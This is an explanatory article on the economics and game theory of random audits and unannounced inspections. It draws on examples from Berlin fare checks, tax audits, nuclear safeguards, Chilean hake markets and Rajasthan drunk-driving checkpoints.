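# Random audits and unannounced inspections as deterrence against strategic evaders

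## What are random audits and unannounced inspections?

A *random audit* is a check on a person, firm or site that an authority has chosen at random. An *unannounced inspection* is one whose date the inspected party doesn't know in advance. Tax offices, employers who test for drugs, anti-doping agencies and nuclear inspectors use one or the other, and often both, mostly because they have far fewer inspectors than things to inspect. They hope that people who could be inspected at any time will always follow the rules.

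Public transport in Berlin is a small-scale example. The stations have no ticket barriers, so anyone can board without paying, and inspectors check tickets on some of the trains. In 2023, according to The Berliner's *How many people were caught without a ticket on Berlin public transport*, the city's transport company BVG made 5.4 million checks and found no ticket in about 5% of them. Deutsche Bahn, which runs the S-Bahn trains, made 11 million checks in the city and found no ticket in about 2.4%. A passenger without a ticket usually has to pay €60. BVG estimates that it loses €20 to 25 million a year to fare dodging, according to Knauth (2026) in *Verkehr*. Knauth writes about FreiFahren, an app on which passengers tell each other where the inspectors are. Someone without a ticket can use it to avoid them by taking a different line. Its developer counts about 40,000 regular users.

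BVG cannot afford to check everyone, and the people it checks respond to how it checks them. So far the company sees no sign that the app's warnings have reduced how many people its inspectors catch. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the number would fall if the app helped fare dodgers escape but rise if it tempted more people to stop buying tickets, and the two effects could offset each other.

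A fare dodger who uses the app is a *strategic evader*, someone who breaks a rule and adapts to how the authority enforces it. Besides the €60 payments, BVG wants its inspectors to achieve *deterrence*, or compliance motivated by the prospect of getting caught and punished.

### What an inspector can leave to chance

An audit or inspection can be random in who is checked, when the check happens, and which items it covers. A tax office that draws one return in a hundred by lot each year selects people at random. The *audit probability* is the chance that a given person, firm or site is checked in a given period, which in this example is 1% a year. A nursing home may know that inspectors will come this year but not which day, so its audit probability is 100% and only the timing is random. An auditor who has opened a tax return can check every deduction or a random few.

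The kind of randomness that matters most depends on what the evader can still change. A cook can scrub a kitchen overnight, so an unpredictable inspection date matters most there. A taxpayer who has already filed a false return can do much less with a month's warning, so it matters more that they can't predict whether auditors will pick that return and that deduction.

Random and unannounced are different properties, though people often confuse them. If an agency picks a factory by lot and gives it four weeks' notice, the inspection is random but announced. If an inspector comes without notice but always in the first week of March, the visits are unannounced but predictable. A *short-notice random inspection* has both properties because it comes at a randomly drawn time, with hours of warning at most.

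The alternatives to a random check each have advantages. A scheduled check is easy to organise, with the right staff present and the records ready. It works well enough where a violation would take months to undo. *Targeted selection* means choosing whom to check by signs of likely violation, such as a restaurant reporting half the income of its neighbours. A for-cause check follows a particular event, such as an accident or a complaint. The arms control version is the *challenge inspection*, which one treaty party demands of another it suspects of a violation.

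Random checks seem wasteful compared with these. By the S-Bahn's figures, about 10.7 million of the 11 million checks were of passengers who had a ticket. The advantage is that nobody can avoid random selection by looking innocent. An evader who learns that the tax office looks for unusual deductions will claim usual ones instead, but this won't change the odds of being picked at random.

Many inspection systems mix these methods. They often start from a *declaration*, the inspected party's account of its own activities, which inspectors then check in full or by sample. Where a site holds military or commercial secrets, the parties may agree on *managed access*, a set of rules that lets the inspected party shield secrets while inspectors check compliance. Shrouding a machine or closing off a room can protect a legitimate secret, but it can also reduce the *detection probability*, the chance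 that a check, once made, finds a violation that is there.

### The deterrence condition

The standard account of when checks deter comes from the economist Gary Becker. In the 1960s, he was driving to Columbia University to examine a student and was running late, so he had to choose between a parking lot and an illegal space on the street. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalls weighing the likelihood of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of the lot. He parked on the street and did not get a ticket. As he walked to the exam, it occurred to him that the city had probably done a similar calculation, setting its patrols and fines based on how it expected drivers to weigh their options.

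The theory he built on this appeared in 1968, and Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, reprints it. It treats an offence as a gamble. Write Y for the offender's income from the offence, f for the punishment expressed in money, q for the chance of conviction, and U for the value the person places on a given income. The expected value of offending is then

q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y),

and the person offends if this is more than they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. Raising either q or f makes the offence less attractive.

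Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to income tax in 1972, in a model that Rablen regards as little more than a special case of Becker's. Sandmo explains in *An Evasive Topic* that, in this model, a taxpayer will hide some income if t > q × θ, where t is the ordinary tax rate, q is now the chance of discovery, and θ is the higher rate paid on hidden income once the tax office finds it. If θ is double the ordinary tax rate, evasion pays unless the chance of discovery is at least one half.

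For inspections it helps to split q into its two parts, the audit probability p and the detection probability d. Suppose an undetected violation brings a gain g. If an inspector finds it, the violator loses the gain and pays a fine F on top. Discovery happens with probability p × d, so on average the violation is worth

(1 − p × d) × g − p × d × F = g − p × d × (g + F).

Violation does not pay, then, if

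**p × d × (g + F) > g.**

This is Sandmo's condition with the inequality reversed, where g is the tax saved on each unit of hidden income and g + F is the penalty rate.

If a violation gains 10 and the fine is 90, getting caught leaves the violator 100 worse off than getting away with it, so p × d must exceed 10% to deter. If every check finds the violation, an audit probability above 10% is enough. If half the checks find it, p must exceed 20%. If only one check in ten finds it, auditing everyone just brings the violator to the break-even point, and with any lower detection probability no audit rate is enough. At a detection probability of 5%, even an authority that audits everyone needs a fine above 190.

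For Berlin, assume that the fare is €4 and that a caught fare dodger pays only the €60. Then g is 4, g + F is 60, and an inspector who sees everyone's ticket has to turn up on more than one ride in fifteen to deter fare dodging. The Berliner reports that the S-Bahn carries fewer people than BVG's network but recorded twice as many checks. S-Bahn passengers therefore probably face the higher audit probability, and a smaller share of them travel without tickets. That fits the theory, although the two networks may also differ in their passengers, their record-keeping and how inspectors pick trains.

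Since only the product of p and d matters, an authority can increase deterrence with more checks or better ones. Across a thousand sites, 100 checks that always find a violation deter as well as 200 that find it half the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states keep their nuclear material out of weapons, plans inspections in these terms. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes between the frequency of an activity and its intensity. Its example of intensity is an inspection of fresh reactor fuel in which inspectors count the items and verify them with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects.

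Higher fines can also make up for fewer inspections. With perfect detection and an audit probability of 1%, the fine in the example would have to exceed 990. Becker argued that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy combines a near-zero chance of conviction with a huge punishment. He saw a tendency toward this policy in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which convicted few offenders and punished them severely. But people cannot pay fines larger than their wealth, and prison costs society money too. Becker also cited estimates from US state data on seven felonies, in which the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of the sentence did.

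Under this condition, announcing where inspections will happen can deter more people than keeping them secret when inspectors are scarce. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) shows this for police on a road. With the numbers used above, drivers gain 10 from speeding on any mile and lose 100 if caught. If each officer patrols one mile of a 100-mile road, five officers in secret, random positions produce an expected loss of 5 per mile, which is less than the gain, so drivers speed on all 100 miles. If the police announce where the five officers are, drivers at least slow down on those five miles. With eleven officers, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so secrecy deters speeding on the whole road, while an announcement deters it on only eleven miles. Random checks may deter nobody if there are too few of them, and guaranteed surveillance of a smaller area can work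 better. Lazear mentions that before the July 4 weekend of 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced on television that it would single out 250 miles of Interstate 80 for checks on drunk drivers.

In his tax version, a return has 100 items that each carry 10 in tax, and auditors can examine five. If they keep their choice of items secret, the taxpayer cheats on everything and the office collects 500 in back taxes and fines. If they announce the five items, the taxpayer pays honestly on those and the office collects 50. The secret policy brings in ten times as much money but deters no cheating, which is a good reason not to measure deterrence by penalties collected.

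The example has a sharp threshold because it assumes that everyone has the same gain. When gains differ, more checks bring people into compliance gradually, and those with the most to gain comply last. If the fine stays at 90 but the gain is 40, p × d has to exceed 31%. An inspection rate that deters people with typical gains can therefore leave the most lucrative violations worth committing.

### What the condition leaves out

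Taken literally, the condition predicts far more cheating than seems plausible. Sandmo notes that realistic audit rates for income tax are well below 10%, while his example requires a rate of 50% to deter evasion, so the model implies that nearly everyone hides income. Critics have taken this as evidence that the model lacks something important. Sandmo thinks much of the model still holds if it is interpreted flexibly.

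People act on their own estimate of the audit probability, and Sandmo cites data indicating that taxpayers' estimates may be much too high. These estimates can change as people gain experience of the inspectors, which the condition does not account for. The average audit rate can also understate the chance of discovery when there is *third-party reporting*, meaning that someone else, such as an employer or bank, sends the authority information about a person or firm. An employee whose employer reports the wage is almost certain to be caught hiding it, however rarely the tax office audits, so the formula should use a probability close to 1 for that income.

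Sandmo adds a term for bad conscience to the taxpayer's calculation, so the tax rate must exceed the expected penalty by a wider margin before cheating becomes attractive. Shame at discovery has a similar effect. Becker likewise said in his Nobel lecture that many people would not commit a crime even if it were profitable and they were in no danger of being caught. The condition therefore best describes people whom conscience does not hold back, who are the ones that matter to an inspector.

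In Sandmo's model, dislike of risk affects how much income a taxpayer hides but not whether they hide any, because they can always hide a very small amount, and even a cautious person will take a very small bet at good odds. But many violations are all-or-nothing. An audit probability somewhat below the one in the formula will deter someone who dislikes risk from committing these, while deterring someone who enjoys risk requires a probability above it.

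The formula also assumes that discovery always leads to punishment. But as Sandmo points out, courts may reject the tax office's estimate of what a taxpayer hid. When conviction is uncertain, F should be smaller than the statutory fine.

### Faults and evaders

Many inspections, such as engineers' tests of brakes and valves, check for wear rather than cheating. A valve's chance of failing this month is the same whether the test falls on a fixed date or a random one, so a regular timetable does no harm and is usually easier to run. Engineers can decide how many valves to test using statistics alone.

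An evader who knows when inspections will happen can plan around them. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain that a party that wants to conceal illegal actions can manipulate the data the inspector sees, which turns a problem of statistical testing into a game between two players. Game theorists usually model the inspector as choosing at random with carefully set probabilities, which is called a "mixed strategy". They also study what the inspector gains from *commitment*, the ability to announce an inspection policy and be believed.

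The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, obstructing inspectors' access, and borrowing nuclear material from another facility for the duration of the inspection. Borrowing is much easier with advance notice, so unannounced inspections make it harder. Dummy assemblies can stay in place all year, so inspectors who only count items will miss them even on an unannounced visit. Detecting them requires a more thorough examination.

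Evaders can also respond by *substitution*, moving a violation to a time, place or form that the check does not cover. Berlin's fare dodgers do this when they switch lines after a warning. BVG's average audit probability may stay the same while theirs drops, and the condition should use theirs. The detection probability can also be lower for evaders than the average suggests. Inspectors who find nine out of ten accidental bookkeeping errors may find a much smaller share of the entries falsified to get past them.

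## When does game theory say inspections should be random?

The deterrence condition takes the audit probability as given, but inspectors choose that probability, partly according to how much cheating they expect. Game theorists have studied this two-sided problem since about 1961, at first to design inspections for a ban on nuclear tests, according to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996).

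### The one-shot game

The simplest version has one inspector and one inspected party, called the inspectee. Each decides without knowing what the other will do. An inspection costs the inspector c and always finds a violation if there is one. The inspector loses h, which is more than c, from an undetected violation. As before, the inspectee gains g from an undetected violation and pays a fine F for a detected one. In each cell, the inspector's payoff comes first.

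| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −c, 0 | −c, −F |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −h, g |

In this game, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee complies, and the inspector would then rather save the cost. If the inspector never inspects, the inspectee violates, and an inspection is then worth its cost. So in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, both must choose at random.

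People are only willing to randomise between options that they value equally, and this determines the probabilities. Complying gives the inspectee 0, while violating gives −pF + (1 − p)g on average, where p is the probability of inspection. These are equal when

p = g / (g + F),

which is the threshold in the deterrence condition when detection is perfect. The inspector pays c to inspect and loses q × h on average by staying away, where q is now the probability of a violation. These are equal when

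q = c / h.

Suppose g is 10, F is 90, c is 1 and h is 20. The inspector then inspects 10% of the time and the inspectee violates 5% of the time. If the legislature raises the fine to 190, the inspection rate falls to 5%, but the violation rate stays at 5% because the fine doesn't appear in the formula for q. Tsebelis (1990) concluded from this kind of model that, under a wide variety of conditions, harsher penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium.

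The adjustment can be pictured as a sequence. A heavier fine leads some people to comply, so inspectors find fewer violations and inspect less, which makes violating attractive again. The public ends up spending less on enforcement, with the same amount of crime.

This depends on the inspector having no stake in the fine. An inspector who keeps the fine earns F − c by inspecting a violator, and the equilibrium violation rate becomes c / (h + F). With the same numbers, raising the fine from 90 to 190 cuts violations from 0.9% to 0.5%. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, ran an experiment on a version of the game in which standard theory also predicts that fines deter violations, and found that they did. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) argues that Tsebelis's puzzle goes away when strategies evolve in a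 finite population. Reaching equilibrium could also take a long time. If inspectors are slow to cut back on inspections, a heavier fine can deter people for years in the meantime.

### Committing to an inspection rate

The violations in this equilibrium persist because the inspector is free to respond to good behaviour by not inspecting. In 1966 Michael Maschler studied "inspector leadership", in which the inspector gives up that freedom. The inspector announces a probability of inspection, then uses a roulette wheel or similar device with verifiable odds to decide whether to inspect (von Stengel 2016, *Recursive Inspection Games*). The inspectee hears the announcement and chooses how to respond. Only the inspector can lead, because an inspectee who is obliged to comply can't announce a plan to violate occasionally.

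Suppose the fine is the original 90 and the inspector announces an inspection rate slightly above 10%. The inspectee's best response is to comply every time, so violations fall from 5% to zero. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 to about 0.1, which is the cost of inspecting one time in ten. The inspection rate has hardly changed, and the inspectee is no worse off than before. Heavier fines also become useful again, because a fine of 190 lets the inspector achieve full compliance by inspecting just over 5% of the time.

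A promise to inspect at random is hard to keep because, once everyone complies, each inspection looks like a waste of money. An inspector who can quietly skip it will be tempted to. A public lottery or a legal minimum number of inspections would make skipping harder. The inspector only has to publish the odds and can still keep the dates secret.

Real inspections also raise false alarms, which could weaken the incentive to comply. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspectee who has been told the procedure will still behave legally when inspections over time can raise false alarms.

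### Spreading a few inspections over time

Arms control treaties often limit inspectors to a quota, such as a few visits a year, and the inspectee can count how many they have used. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how to use such a quota. His inspector might check items from an assembly line to enforce a limit on military production, or check seismic events for secret explosions to enforce a test ban.

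The smallest nontrivial case has two periods and one inspection. The inspectee can violate at most once, and sees whether the inspector comes in the first period. The inspector gets +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the inspectee gets the opposite. If the inspectee can predict when the inspection will happen, it violates in the other period and the inspector is certain to lose 1.

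The inspector's payoffs from the choices in period 1 are as follows.

| | Inspectee complies in period 1 | Inspectee violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because the inspector has no inspections left, so the inspectee can safely violate in period 2. The bottom left entry is 0 because the inspector is certain to inspect in period 2, so the inspectee complies.

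Let p be the probability that the inspector comes in period 1. If the inspectee complies in that period, the inspector's average payoff is −p. If the inspectee violates, it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The inspector protects against both choices by making the two payoffs equal, so −p = 2p − 1 and **p = 1/3**. The value of the game to the inspector is **−1/3**. The same calculation for the inspectee gives a 1/3 probability of violating in period 1.

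Randomising therefore cuts the inspector's loss from 1 to 1/3. The inspector usually waits, because the inspectee will comply in period 2 only if the inspection is still unused. If the inspectee couldn't see whether the inspection had already happened, the inspector could choose the period by coin toss and lose nothing on average, so being able to see it is worth 1/3 to the inspectee.

Longer games follow the same pattern because each period leaves a smaller version of the game. Write v(n, m) for the inspector's value with n periods and m inspections left. After a period in which the inspectee complies, the remaining game is worth v(n − 1, m − 1) if the inspector came and v(n − 1, m) if not. Putting these into the left column of the table and solving as before gives

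v(n, m) = [v(n − 1, m) + v(n − 1, m − 1)] / [2 + v(n − 1, m) − v(n − 1, m − 1)].

The starting values are v(n, m) = 0 when there are enough inspections for every period, and v(n, 0) = −1 when there are periods left but no inspections. From these, one can work up to a game of any length. Dresher also found a direct formula,

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n.

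Over twelve months, the inspector loses about 0.85 with one inspection, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six. The best plan for a single inspection is to inspect in each month from January to November with probability 1/13 and in December with probability 2/13.

Von Stengel extended the game to inspectees who violate repeatedly for different rewards. One of his examples is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the most valuable theft is the one that completes a bomb. The inspector's best probabilities don't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so it doesn't matter that the inspector wouldn't know this number. This requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to its reward.

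Commitment doesn't help the inspector in Dresher's version, because the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. Maschler assumed instead that even a detected violation is bad for the inspector, because it means the inspection regime has failed. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 1/2 from a detected one. Then in the two-period game without commitment, the inspectee violates in period 1 with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. If the inspector commits to the same 1/3 chance of inspection in period 1, or slightly more, the inspectee always complies in that period and the inspector's average loss falls to about 1/3.

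The remaining loss comes from the quota. If the inspection happens in period 1, the inspectee knows that no more are coming and violates in period 2. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device. The inspectee would then never know whether an inspection was the last, although nobody could say in advance how many there would be.

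### Announcing where inspectors will be

Surprise works better in all these models, but their inspectors have enough visits or large enough penalties for a small chance of inspection to matter. In Lazear's example, five officers patrol a 100-mile road, and the chance of being caught is too small, given the fine, for secrecy to work well. Announcing the officers' positions therefore deters more speeding than hiding them. More generally, announcing works better in his model when the gain from a violation is more than the expected penalty under secrecy but less than the full penalty.

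Lazear also considers a middle option, in which the police announce which stretch of road they are patrolling but not where on it they are. If a driver gains 10 per mile by speeding and loses 100 if caught, five officers hidden on an announced stretch of 49 miles produce an expected loss of 10.2 per mile. That deters speeding on all 49 miles, nearly ten times as many as announcing each officer's position. The California campaign on Interstate 80 took this approach. Lazear's argument is therefore less against random inspection than against spreading it too thinly.

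An authority should concentrate its inspections if most people gain a lot from violating the rules, because thin coverage would deter hardly anyone. If most gain little, even a small expected penalty deters them, and the authority should cover everything. Lazear wrote the paper about school exams, where the violation is not learning the material. Teachers tell young children exactly which ten words will be on Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may only learn which books or subject area the exam will draw on.

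*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* makes a similar case for treating identical people differently. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) imagine 100 citizens, half of whom never commit crimes, while the other half do unless they are certain to be caught. The police can't tell them apart and can check only 50. If they check people at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 would-be offenders commit crimes. Now suppose half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, eye colour is unrelated to crime, and the police announce they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. Then only the 25 would-be offenders with blue eyes commit crimes.

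In general, whether the police should treat everyone alike depends on how the offence rate responds to more policing. Equal treatment is best if each extra unit of policing deters fewer people than the last. If, over some range, each extra unit deters more people than the last, it can be better to divide people into a heavily policed group and a lightly policed one. The police never need more than two groups. They choose the groups arbitrarily but must tell people which one they are in.

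Eeckhout and colleagues applied this to speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The police announced a section of motorway and a six-hour window, but hid the radar and didn't reveal its exact location, direction or hours. They set the schedule at least a month ahead and tried to make it as random as possible. On one motorway in 2000, the estimated chance of monitoring was about 26% during an announced window and 1% on days without announcements.

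In 2002, police ticketed 3.2% of the vehicles that passed announced radar and 4.2% of those that passed unannounced radar, but in the first half of 2003 they ticketed 1.8% at announced checks and 1.2% at unannounced ones. These figures don't adjust for differences in roads or driving times, so they are weak evidence either way about whether announcing checks works. Eeckhout and colleagues estimated from their model that the benefit of slightly more enforcement, in lives saved, was close to its cost.

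The theory also applies only if people stay in their group. Citizens in the example can't change their eye colour, and the authors argue that Belgian drivers had little reason to change their route or travel time. The alternatives to the motorway were slow country roads, while driving 20 km/h slower on a whole section added about three minutes. Strategic evaders can often move more easily. Someone who needs only one unguarded warehouse to hide a banned activity can use an announcement to avoid the places that will be inspected.

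### Punishing in a fixed order

Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer studied a different shortage, in which an authority can see violations but can't punish them all. The more people violate, the less likely each is to be punished, so a population can settle at either a high or a low crime rate. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman's account of the work, gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each $10, the penalty is $15, and the authority can punish only one person per round.

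If both violate and the authority picks one at random to punish, each expects to pay $7.50, which is cheaper than complying. So both violate, and the authority punishes one. Suppose the authority instead announces that it will punish Al if both violate. Al would then be certain to pay the $15 penalty if he violated, so he complies. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he complies too. Nobody violates and nobody is punished, even though the authority can still punish only one person. The argument extends to any number of people, because the first violator in the announced order would be certain to be punished.

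Kleiman calls the practical version "dynamic concentration". The authority focuses on a few offenders until they comply, then uses the freed capacity to target more people. A temporary increase in capacity can similarly have a lasting effect by tipping the population into the low-crime state. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, Kleiman recommends concentrating on particular offences, offenders, times and places, and warning people directly. *A Dynamic Theory of Deterrence and Compliance* (Bekar and Carlaw, 2022) finds similar feedback in a model where people judge their risk from recent violations and arrests. This feedback can produce waves of high and low crime.

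A fixed order works when violations are easy to see but the authority can punish only some of them. Kleiman's authority knows who has violated before it decides whom to punish, whereas a tax office has to audit someone to find out. If the office can audit only one of two taxpayers and announces that it will be Al, Al complies but Bob knows he is safe.

### Random or regular timing

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models when a regulator should return to the same firm. The firm's quality switches between high and low at random times, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm profits from its reputation. The regulator can pay to inspect the firm's current quality, publishes the result, and commits in advance to an inspection policy that keeps the firm working as hard as it can.

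If the regulator cares only about incentives, the cheapest policy has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the chance of an inspection in the next moment is always the same, however long ago the last one was. For example, a regulator could draw lots every day with a 1% chance of a visit. If a firm instead gets exactly one visit a year on a secret date, it can relax for the rest of the year once the visit is over. A constant rate prevents these lulls, and the regulator doesn't pay for more inspections at other times than it needs to keep the firm working.

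If the regulator mainly wants information, regular reviews are better. Another visit soon after an inspection would tell it little, because the firm's quality has had little time to change. Varas and colleagues give the example of some aircraft checks that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires every 400 to 600 flight hours, where finding a hazard matters more than motivating anyone.

When both purposes matter, the best policy exempts a recently inspected firm from inspection for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others in a pool where each firm not yet inspected faces a constant chance of inspection at every moment. The model leaves out fines, and the authors expect that direct financial incentives would shift the balance toward regular reviews.

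Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, find that timing should also depend on the kind of work. In their model, an employee works on a project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Shirking leaves evidence that never disappears, and the employer ends the project if an inspection finds it. The employer commits to the cheapest inspection policy that keeps the employee working. Random inspections at a constant hazard rate are best if work mainly prevents breakdowns, as in a bank's risk management, while regular inspections are best if work mainly produces breakthroughs, as at a start-up.

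An inspection happens only if the project lasts until the inspection date. Suppose a properly run project has an 80% chance of lasting until an early date, 50% until a middle date and 20% until a late one. The employer has a 50% chance of having to pay for an inspection whether they plan it for the middle date or toss a coin to choose between the early and late dates.

If shirking doubles the rate at which projects end, because it causes breakdowns, the three chances of survival become 64%, 25% and 4%. An inspection on the fixed date then catches a shirker 25% of the time, and one timed by the coin toss 34%, because the early inspection comes before most of the breakdowns. If shirking instead halves that rate, because shirkers' projects don't end in breakthroughs, the chances become 89%, 71% and 45%. An inspection on the fixed date then catches a shirker 71% of the time, and one timed by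 the coin toss 67%.

These figures are for inspections that always find past shirking. If shirking only sometimes leaves evidence, a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new, so the employer should space inspections out. Regular timing is best even for preventing breakdowns when inspections are imprecise enough, but when they are fairly precise, the best policy for that goal is again a holiday followed by random inspections.

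Ball and Knoepfle also find that regular timing is generally best in their model when there are no breakthroughs or breakdowns. Their result differs from that of Varas and colleagues because evidence lasts in their model. If an employee's shirking leaves evidence in March, a scheduled inspection in June will still find it, so knowing the date doesn't help the employee. Knowing the date would help a great deal if the employee could destroy the evidence in May.

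## Do people comply more when they cannot predict the inspection?

Theories about the timing of inspections are hard to test because inspectors usually see how people behave only during inspections. If a kitchen is clean at every visit, the inspection reports look the same whether it is clean all year or only on those days. Researchers have therefore used undercover shoppers, accident records, satellites and payrolls to study how people behave between inspections.

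People can often predict an unannounced inspection from a weekly routine or the time since the last visit. The most useful comparison is therefore often between unannounced inspections that are easy to predict and ones that are not.

### Fish sellers in Chile

The most direct test comes from Chile, which bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Most hake comes from small boats based in hundreds of villages, so the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, decided to police the outdoor markets rather than the boats. Vendors travel in groups called circuits, which set up in different markets on different days of the week.

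In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe a trial covering 106 circuits in September 2015, 83 of which they randomly assigned to receive inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of these on a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the researchers randomized the days but kept the number of visits per week the same. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

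To find out what vendors sold when no inspector was there, the researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. The shoppers, mostly women between 40 and 50 like the markets' typical customers, made about 900 visits to stalls. Hake sales fell during the month even in circuits without inspections. Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls selling hake by a further 19 percentage points, compared with 6 points for predictable ones, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

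If the two schedules worked equally well, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The true gap could plausibly be from about 1 to 26 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that unpredictability helped, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how much.

Vendors who faced regular inspections seem to have shifted their hake sales to avoid them. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake, and less likely to hide it, in markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result because Sernapesca chose which of a circuit's markets to visit, partly for convenience.

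Unpredictable inspections cost 10% more than predictable ones because inspectors had to be on call for longer. But the authors estimate that they saved three times as many fish, at $4.51 per fish instead of $13.11. Sernapesca also tested letters, flyers and posters asking consumers not to buy hake, which cost $4.98 per fish saved. The government chose to expand this campaign, which would not need revising as vendors found new ways around inspections.

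### What each visit teaches an evader

The researchers also varied how often inspectors came. Sales fell by 16 points in circuits with one visit a week and by 7 points in circuits with two. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.28), so the trial doesn't show that the extra visits did harm, but it found no sign that they helped.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the pattern with a model in which vendors learn from inspections. Each visit raises a vendor's estimate of the probability of an audit, but it also shows the vendor how inspectors search, for example that they rarely look in the coolers at the back of the stall. The vendor can use this to lower the probability that the next audit detects a violation. Deterrence depends on the product of the two probabilities, so an extra visit can weaken it.

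Suppose a vendor thinks there is a 30% chance of an inspection on any given day, and that an inspector would find the hake 90% of the time. The chance of getting caught is then 27%. After several more visits, the vendor puts the chance of an inspection at 40% but has learned to hide the fish well enough that inspectors would find it only half the time. The chance of getting caught has fallen to 20%, even though the vendor expects more inspections.

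Hiding fish makes it harder to sell, since passing customers can't see it. In the model, vendors start hiding fish only once they are good enough at it that the lower risk of a fine outweighs this drawback. In the simulation, frequent inspections work better than less frequent ones at first, worse between about the 12th and 24th periods, and better again in the long run, once vendors on either schedule have little left to learn. The argument for inspecting less often therefore applies to short campaigns, such as a one-month ban.

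The mystery shoppers recorded two tricks. Some vendors kept hake out of sight and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, before the ban. The law made no exception for frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who made this claim. Many of these vendors told the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell supposedly frozen hake.

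After inspections began, 7.2% of vendors in inspected circuits sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. The shoppers found neither in uninspected markets more than 10 km from an inspected one. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of the two tricks.

Because of these tricks, counting only the fresh hake on display overstates how much the inspections protected the fish. In circuits that had inspections but no consumer campaign, the share of stalls displaying fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points. When hidden and "frozen" hake are also counted, the fall was 13 points and no longer statistically significant.

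The researchers registered the trial before they finished collecting data, but they did not specify the tests of the learning model in advance. This left them more freedom to pick tests that supported the model, so the evidence on learning is weaker than the evidence from comparing schedules. The shoppers recorded only whether a stall sold hake, because asking how much it sold would have raised suspicion.

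### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trial with 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations always held their checkpoints at the top-ranked place, on the same day of the week where possible. Others rotated among all three places on random days. A control group carried on as usual, with almost no checkpoints.

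For fixed and rotating checkpoints combined, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% over the campaign and the 90 days after it. The paper's abstract gives these figures as the effect of rotating checkpoints, but the results section gives them as the average for both kinds. Rotating checkpoints alone cut night accidents by 35% and night deaths by 36%, although the figure for deaths is less certain (p = 0.08). Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two kinds is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

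Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Police at fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the weeks went by, and fewer at stations that held checkpoints more often. The number caught per night at rotating checkpoints hardly fell over time or with more frequent checkpoints.

The evidence on where the drivers went is less clear. After the campaign, police held one last checkpoint at the second-ranked place in each area. In areas that had had a fixed checkpoint, they caught about 32% fewer drunk drivers there than in control areas, although this estimate is imprecise. They should have caught more if drivers had moved there to avoid the fixed checkpoint. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met police on the best road assumed that the second was risky too and tried the third. This explanation comes from a model of driver behaviour that they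 fitted to the data.

In Rajasthan, rotating checkpoints were harder to predict, but they also covered three roads instead of one, so the trial can't separate the two effects. The Chilean study has a milder version of this problem, because inspectors who came on a different day usually found the vendors in a different market. The Rajasthan police also held only about 63% of the planned checkpoints, though this share did not differ significantly between the two strategies.

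In the model's simulations, the best way to use 20 checkpoints depends on what drivers believe about enforcement. Drivers in Rajasthan had seen almost no enforcement before. Given their beliefs, police do best to spread the checkpoints over 100 days and hold 60% of them away from the best road, which cuts simulated drunk driving by 67%. If drivers already have accurate beliefs about how the police run such campaigns, it is better to hold all 20 within 20 days, with 90% on the best road, which cuts it by 97%. The police still need a few checkpoints elsewhere, because drivers would otherwise know that the other roads had none.

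### Cleaner air on monitoring days

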